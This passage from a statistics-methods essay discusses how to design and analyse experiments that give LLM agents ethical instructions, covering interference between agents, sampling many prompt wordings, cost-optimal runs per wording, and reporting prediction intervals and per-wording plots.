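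This calculation assumes that a wording affects only the agent that reads it. Statisticians call it interference when one participant's treatment affects another participant's outcome, and interacting agents interfere with one another almost by definition. Suppose a wording that raises its own agent's score by 10 points also raises the scores of the nine other agents by 1 point each, so that it adds 19 points to the group's total instead of 10. If every wording affects the other agents in the same proportion, each wording's effect on the average is 1.9 times as large, and the standard deviation of the combined effect rises from 3.2 to 6.0 points. If the whole group follows one agent's proposal, the average may depend on that agent's wording alone, with no other wordings to offset its effect.

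Interference also makes the effect of an individual wording hard to identify. In the example, the wording raises its own agent by 10 points and each of the others by 1, so an experimenter who compares agents within simulations would put its effect at 9 points. But if she gave that wording to all ten agents, the group's average would rise by 19.

The two ways of assigning wordings can produce different averages. Suppose one wording in ten makes an agent fish so heavily that it destroys the stock by itself. If all ten agents share a wording, the stock collapses in 10% of simulations. If each agent draws its own, the stock survives only when none of the ten draws that wording, so it collapses in about 65% of simulations.

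Whether the agents in a group should share a wording therefore depends on the claim. A company that will deploy ten copies of an agent with one prompt should test groups that share a wording. Someone studying a market in which every owner writes their own prompt should test groups with different wordings. In both cases the simulation is the unit of analysis.

### Gupta's altruistic and selfish villagers

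In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) wrote eight short texts for agents playing altruistic villagers, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and eight for selfish ones, such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". Each of the ten villagers in a simulation started with a text drawn at random from the eight for its type.

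The villagers fished in a shared lake, had to eat a fixed amount each day and could punish one another. The researchers tested seven language models with all-altruistic, all-selfish and mixed groups, in a harsh environment where fish regrew slowly and a rich one where they regrew quickly. They ran each combination ten times. Each run lasted 50 rounds unless the fish stock collapsed or a villager starved first.

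Altruism did not consistently help groups survive. In the harsh environment, it helped groups of larger models last longer, but groups of smaller models collapsed early regardless of their starting texts. In the rich environment, smaller models often lasted longer with selfish texts, because altruistic villagers sometimes caught too little and starved. In that environment, the share of altruists explained about 2% of the variance in survival time, compared with 28% for the choice of model.

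Gupta and colleagues avoided pseudoreplication in this comparison by analysing one survival time per simulation. Their analysis included the model and the share of altruists as factors, but not the starting texts. Each simulation drew a new mixture of texts, so the variation between simulations includes the effect of the mixture. It doesn't include the error from having only eight texts of each type to draw from. If the effects of the texts added up, the standard error from this source when comparing all-altruistic with all-selfish groups would be half the standard deviation between wordings (√(2/8)), however many simulations they ran. With one text per type, it would be almost three times as large.

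The eight altruistic texts also state somewhat different values. "Follow the community guidelines strictly" is an instruction to obey, so its effect depends on what the community decides. In the printed examples from the rich environment, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 villagers began by proposing that everyone fish at full effort, so an obedient villager would have done the same.

Interference was central to the design. Every round, the villagers saw how the others had done, rewrote their strategies and voted on a shared policy. The software then copied the winning proposal word for word into everyone's prompt. A starting text could therefore affect villagers who had never seen it, and the villager that started with it might soon replace it. A random intercept for each villager's starting text would not capture these effects. If the records show which text each villager drew, a reanalysis could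 instead relate each simulation's survival time to the number of villagers that started with each text.

One of the follow-up tests has a different problem with independence, because it appears to count some simulations on both sides of the comparison. Gupta and colleagues compared groups that had neither social learning nor a shared policy, which lasted 16.2 rounds on average, with the overall average of 21.0. The reported degrees of freedom match a comparison of those 180 simulations with all 720, including the same 180. The other 540 must have averaged about 22.6 rounds, so the gap between the 180 and the rest is larger than the reported one, and the conclusion stands.

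### Random dilemmas in group discussions

Experimenters also have to decide how to treat scenarios when agents interact. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, treated moral dilemmas as a random factor. Their agents had no stated ethical objective. Six language models rated how acceptable a decision was, from 1 to 7, either alone or in groups of two or three that discussed it for six rounds. The main formula was:

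```
opinion ~ Group + (Rep | item)
```

Here `item` is the dilemma, which gets its own intercept, and `Rep` is the repetition number. In personal dilemmas, where someone directly harms one person to help several, groups gave higher ratings than lone agents, by 0.59 in log-odds (standard error 0.05). The difference was not significant in impersonal dilemmas.

The formula has no term for the discussion, although the agents clearly influence one another. In the example that Keshmirian and colleagues print, two agents start with ratings of 2 and 3 and move up together to 6. But this probably doesn't explain the result for personal dilemmas. If each agent in a group of three contributes one final rating, the design effect can't exceed 3, and even at 3 the difference would still be nearly seven standard errors from zero. If the analysis counted all 21 ratings from such a group and they were perfectly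 correlated, the difference would still be about 2.6 standard errors from zero.

The formula also lacks a random slope for `Group`, which may matter more. The published estimates don't show how much the effect of discussion varies between dilemmas, so the standard error may be too small for a claim about personal dilemmas in general.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of having partners. Agents in groups were asked to reach a consensus and wrote six responses before their final one, while the lone agents answered once. Solitary agents in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues also changed their answers after writing at length, so a fairer control would have each lone agent reconsider the dilemma six times before giving its final rating.

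## How many wordings to use, and what to report

An experimenter who counts each simulation as one observation still has to decide how many wordings to write and how many simulations to run with each. Psychotherapy researchers face a similar question. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) give the example of a researcher who compares a new treatment for depression with the standard one. Each therapist uses one of the treatments on several patients, and the researcher wants a conclusion that holds for other therapists as well as other patients. If she has only two therapists per treatment, adding more patients won't be enough to support that conclusion. In an experiment on stated values, the wordings correspond to the therapists and the simulations to the patients.

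### Why extra runs stop helping

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment detects a real effect of a given size. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, explained that conventional power calculations ignore random variation between stimuli, so they don't suit experiments that sample stimuli. When all participants respond to the same stimuli, adding participants raises power only up to a ceiling, which may be low.

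Running a language model more times also helps only up to a similar limit. The table uses the earlier example, in which the true difference between two values is 12 points, the standard deviation between wordings is 10, and the standard deviation between runs is 20.

| Wordings per value | Power with 100 runs per value | Power with unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 11% |
| 5 | 33% | 39% |
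| 10 | 57% | 72% |
| 20 | 79% | 96% |

Twenty wordings with five runs each are more likely to reveal the difference than ten wordings with any number of runs.

Detecting smaller effects takes many more wordings. With five runs per wording, the experimenter would need about 114 wordings per value to detect a difference of 5 points with 80% power. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* cites simulations suggesting that researchers may need more than 100 stimuli to detect smaller effects. It warns that so many stimuli can tire human participants and make their answers less valid. Agents that start every run with an empty memory don't have this problem.

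Brain-imaging researchers have also used too few stimuli. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* reanalysed several datasets and found much smaller standardised effects after accounting for variation between stimuli, probably because the original experiments used so few.

### The best number of runs per wording

More wordings are better if they cost nothing, but someone has to write and check them. Suppose a wording costs c, a run costs r, and each value has W wordings with R runs each. The cost per value is W(c + rR), and the variance of the value's average is (wording variance + run variance/R)/W. For a fixed budget B, the experimenter can afford B/(c + rR) wordings, so the variance becomes:

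**(wording variance + run variance/R) × (c + rR) / B**

When we multiply this out, only two terms depend on R. One is wording variance × rR, which grows with R because money spent on runs can't buy wordings. The other is run variance × c/R, which shrinks as extra runs average out the noise. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at:

**best R = √((c/r) × (run variance/wording variance))**

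In the example, the run variance is 4 times the wording variance. If a wording also costs 4 times as much as a run, the best number of runs per wording is √(4 × 4) = 4. Here are some ways to spend a budget worth 240 runs on each value:

| Runs per wording | Wordings per value | Standard error of the value effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 40 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 30 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 20 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 10 | 4.9 |
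| 116 | 2 | 10.2 |

Two or eight runs per wording are nearly as good as four, so a rough estimate of the variances from a small pilot is enough. The relative costs of wordings and runs can matter more. The formula gives 100 runs per wording if an expert's wording costs 2,500 times as much as one round of the dictator game, but only one if a long simulation costs four times as much as a paraphrase from a language model.

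The same formula applies to sentence frames that the experimenter completes once for each value, except that the slope variance replaces the wording variance and c is the cost of a frame with both completions.

One run per wording is enough to test the value effect, but not to separate the variance between wordings from the variance between runs. In the example, the wording variance of 100 and the run variance of 400 give the scores for a value a total variance of 500. Swapping the two variances would leave the total and the standard error unchanged. Similarly, if agents cooperate under 14 of 20 wordings, every wording might produce cooperation 70% of the time, or 14 wordings might always produce it and six never. Running even some of the wordings twice would help distinguish these cases, because two runs of the same text can differ only by chance.

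### Who should write the wordings

An experimenter who writes all the wordings herself can make sure they fit her definition of each value, but they will share her style. She also knows which result she hopes for, and might write her clearest sentences for one value without noticing.

Independent writers produce more variety, though some of it will come from disagreement about what the value requires. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* shows how much results can vary when different people design the materials, using the experiments by Landy and colleagues and a study that tested the effect of competition on moral behaviour with 45 crowd-sourced designs. The standard deviation of the true effect between designs ranged from 0.14 to 0.78 in units of Cohen's d (standard deviations of the outcome). Effects would probably vary less between paraphrases alone. Sentences by the same writer may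 also resemble one another, so if each writer supplies several for both values, the model needs another term, `(1 + value | writer)`.

A language model can quickly write hundreds of paraphrases, but they may stay close to the original sentence, as GPT-4o's did in MoralSim. The model may also soften a strict duty, turning "never" into "avoid", or add a helpful reason. If the same model then plays the game, it might follow its own phrasing unusually well, so the experimenter should use a different model, or several, to write the texts.

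Existing texts have the advantage that nobody wrote them for the experiment. But companies' real prompts contain many other instructions, and philosophers usually give arguments along with their principles. Models' training data also includes a great deal of writing about famous sentences. An agent that receives John Stuart Mill's statement that actions are right "in proportion as they tend to promote happiness" may draw on a century and a half of commentary as well as on the sentence itself.

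The source of the wordings should depend on the population of wordings that the conclusion is about. A researcher who wants to know how developers' instructions work should ask developers to write them. Using two sources would also let the researcher check whether the value effect differs between them.

Matched sentence frames prevent some of the bias, whoever does the writing, because a blunt writer who has to use the same frame for both values will be blunt about both.

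*Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis, 2025) argues that psychologists usually choose stimuli unsystematically and don't document how, which makes confounds likely. It recommends Mix-and-Match, a reproducible procedure for stratified sampling, which means dividing the possible stimuli into categories and sampling from each. For ethical instructions, the categories could be polite and blunt, short and long, or sentences that name the value and sentences that define it. Drawing equally from each category for both values ensures that neither value gets all the blunt wordings.

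### A design for the shared-resource game

Suppose an experimenter tests whether agents conserve a shared resource better when told to maximise total welfare or to keep their agreements. Keeping agreements is only one duty, so her conclusion won't cover deontology as a whole. But if she told agents to "follow your duties", they would have to guess which duties she meant.

She uses GovSim's lake, pasture and river scenarios, with five agents and up to twelve months. She removes the usual rule that each agent's goal is to make money, because it would compete with the stated objective. All five agents in a simulation get the same wording. Each simulation gets one score, the percentage of the twelve months in which the group takes no more than the sustainable limit, and months after a collapse count as failures. Neither instruction mentions this outcome. If nearly every pilot simulation scores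 0 or 100, she makes the game easier or harder before the main experiment.

Thirty people who have studied ethics, and who know nothing about the game, each write one matched pair of sentences. Judges who haven't seen any results then reject a pair if:

- either sentence requires a different choice from its value's definition in a set of test cases;
- either sentence adds a fact or an argument;
- either sentence mentions conservation, limits or natural resources;
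- the two sentences differ in length by more than five words.

The experimenter puts the pairs in random order and uses the first 24 that pass. She publishes these rules before the first run, along with a rule for replies that the software can't read. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments by Ye and colleagues, the software prompted the agent once more and counted the reply as defection if it was still unreadable. A wording that produced more unreadable replies would look less cooperative for that reason alone. A safer rule is to report how often such replies occur under each wording, and to give the main result both with and without the affected simulations.

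She chooses the number of runs per wording based on cost and variance. Suppose each usable wording costs $13.50 and each simulation costs 50 cents. She tests three language models from different developers on the same wordings, so each model's share of a wording's cost is $4.50, the cost of nine simulations. With a run variance four times the wording variance, the formula gives √(9 × 4) = 6 runs per wording in each model, or two in each scenario. In total, she pays $648 for the 48 wordings and $432 for 864 simulations.

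She runs the simulations in random order. If a company changes its model halfway through, the change will then affect both values about equally.

The analysis for each language model is:

```
score ~ value * scenario + (1 + value | pair) + (1 | wording:scenario)
```

Here `pair` works like a sentence frame, because each pair contains one sentence for each value. She treats the three scenarios as fixed and codes them so that the coefficient for `value` is the average effect over all three, rather than the effect in the lake scenario alone. To check whether the value effect differs between two language models, she can calculate it for each pair in both models and test the 24 differences.

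If the standard deviation is 10 points between wordings and 20 between runs, and a wording has the same effect in every scenario, the standard error of the value effect in each model would be about 3.7 points. The power to detect a 12-point difference would be about 87%, before any correction for testing three models. A 5-point difference would usually go undetected.

If simulations cost $4.50 each, the best number of simulations would fall to two per wording in each model. She could then run each combination of wording and model in two of the three scenarios, chosen at random. Psychologists who show each participant only some of the stimuli call this planned missingness.

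### What to report

Lin lists details that any psychological experiment with language models should report, including the exact prompts, the model version and date, the settings, the raw outputs, the unit of analysis and the rule for when to stop collecting data. Companies sometimes update a model without announcing it, so the name of the model isn't enough. An experiment on stated values should also report:

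- every wording, including those the judges rejected and why, so that readers can check whether the texts state the same value;
- the value effect with its confidence interval, because a significance test alone doesn't show how large the effect might be;
- the standard deviation between wordings, which other experimenters need in order to plan their own studies;
- a prediction interval, which shows what to expect from a wording that wasn't in the experiment;
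- a plot of the results for each wording, because a few odd texts can produce an average.

The confidence interval and the prediction interval answer different questions. The first gives a range for the average over all wordings, and the second a range for the average result of a single new wording over many runs. For one value, the prediction interval is:

**average ± t × √(wording variance + squared standard error of the average)**

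Here, t is the usual multiplier for a 95% interval, about 2.1 with 20 wordings. Suppose that in the earlier experiment, with 20 wordings per value and five runs per wording, utilitarian agents scored 60 points and the other agents scored 48.

| | Confidence interval for the average | Prediction interval for new wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | 54 to 66 | 38 to 82 |
| Difference between the values | 3 to 21 | −18 to 42 |

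The utilitarian instructions work better on average, but a developer who writes one new sentence for each value could easily get the opposite result. A paper that reported only the first column would make her too confident.

### Plotting each wording

A stimulus plot, as Simonsohn describes it, has two panels. One shows each stimulus's average result in both conditions. The other sorts the differences between conditions from smallest to largest and adds the curve we would expect if every stimulus had the same true effect. Readers need this curve because chance alone produces a spread. If the standard deviation between runs is 20 points, the best and worst of 20 equally effective wordings, with five runs each, would typically differ by about 33 points.

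Simonsohn applied the plot to a study of whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret wrongdoing when it was intentional. The study used 20 pairs of stories and reported a clear average effect, but the plot showed no such effect in nearly half the pairs. The largest effect came from a pair about a man who cuts himself, either deliberately or while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn and his colleagues wondered whether people wanted to reveal the deliberate harm to get him help rather than to punish wrongdoing.

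An average effect near zero can also hide effects in opposite directions. In another study, people chose partners for a task from photographs, and on average they chose Black partners equally often whether the pose was expansive or constricted. The original authors concluded that pose made no difference for Black partners. But pose had a significant effect, in one direction or the other, for about half of the individual partners. One man was chosen 47% of the time in the constricted pose and 13% in the expansive one. The paper didn't include the photographs, and Simonsohn's team asked for them without success, so they couldn't look for an explanation. Readers would have the same problem if a paper reported that one utilitarian sentence halved cooperation but didn't include the sentence.

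Simonsohn and his colleagues reject treating stimuli as a random sample from a population. They think five to ten well-chosen stimuli are often more than enough, and that consistency between stimuli matters more than the average effect. Simonsohn also points out that a mixed-effects model assumes effects are spread symmetrically around their average, which may not be true. For example, half the wordings might have no effect while the other half have a large one.

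Fitting a mixed-effects model is no substitute for looking at the individual results. In Greene's research on moral dilemmas, plotting those results would probably have exposed the faulty texts years earlier. The prediction interval also relies on symmetry, and it can be badly wrong if the wordings fall into two groups.

Five to ten wordings per value are probably too few for most comparisons of ethical objectives, though. In the studies that Simonsohn plots, each pair of stimuli differs mainly in the feature under study, such as a person's pose. Nobody can match a utilitarian and a deontological sentence that closely, so more irrelevant variation remains. Researchers who want to draw conclusions about untested sentences also need to estimate the wording variance, and five wordings give a poor estimate. The two approaches work well together because the experimenter can choose wordings from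 planned categories, plot each result and still include the variation between wordings in the margin of error.

### Robustness audits and their cost

In May 2026, Ye and colleagues called on researchers to stop drawing scientific claims from language model simulations without first testing how much the results depend on arbitrary choices. In their proposed five-step audit, researchers state the claim, list the choices that might affect it, decide in advance which alternatives to test and what would count as preserving the claim, report how much the results change, and limit the conclusion accordingly. They then classify the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation or inconclusive. The audit can be modest for a simulation that only suggests hypotheses but should be most demanding for one that informs policy.

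Their evidence for the problem is strong. In an October follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that when two GPT-5.2 agents play each other, cooperation differs by 75 points between the prose and list formats (95% confidence interval 62 to 88). The largest difference between formats in DeepSeek-V3.2 was 8 points, up from 1 in May.

The follow-up also gives a reason to audit the whole simulation instead of one agent at a time. In three of the models, the gap between prose and list was larger when two agents played each other than when an agent played a fixed program, but in DeepSeek-V3.2 it was about 9 points smaller.

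An audit's result can be unreliable. Both papers include a simulated social network where agents reply to and share one another's posts. In the May paper, showing GPT-5.2 agents more posts made them interact significantly more with like-minded agents, while changing how often agents became active had no significant effect. In the October paper, activity had a significant effect and the number of posts did not. The settings may have differed between the papers, but a researcher who had relied on the May results would have worried about the wrong choice. Ye and colleagues warn that a non-significant result isn't proof of robustness.

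The audit also needs a rule for how many alternative wordings to test. The follow-up summarises the prisoner's dilemma results by the largest difference between any two wordings, so a careful researcher who tried twenty would tend to look worse than one who tried three. The standard deviation between wordings is a fairer measure. For a comparison of values, the audit should also focus on whether the difference between values persists across wordings.

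One objection to testing every combination of choices is that it would take too many simulations. Ye and colleagues list 13 kinds of choices, and testing three options for each in every combination would require about 1.6 million versions of a simulation. They reply that researchers can concentrate on the choices most likely to affect their claim and report which ones they left untested. This is reasonable, though researchers may skip a choice because they wrongly believe it doesn't matter.

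The objection has little force against sampling wordings, because the experimenter can divide the runs she already planned among more texts, and the only extra work is writing and checking them. She can handle many other arbitrary choices similarly, by randomizing the format, the order of the options and the agents' names for each simulation. The scores will vary more from run to run, but the average will no longer depend on a single arbitrary combination.
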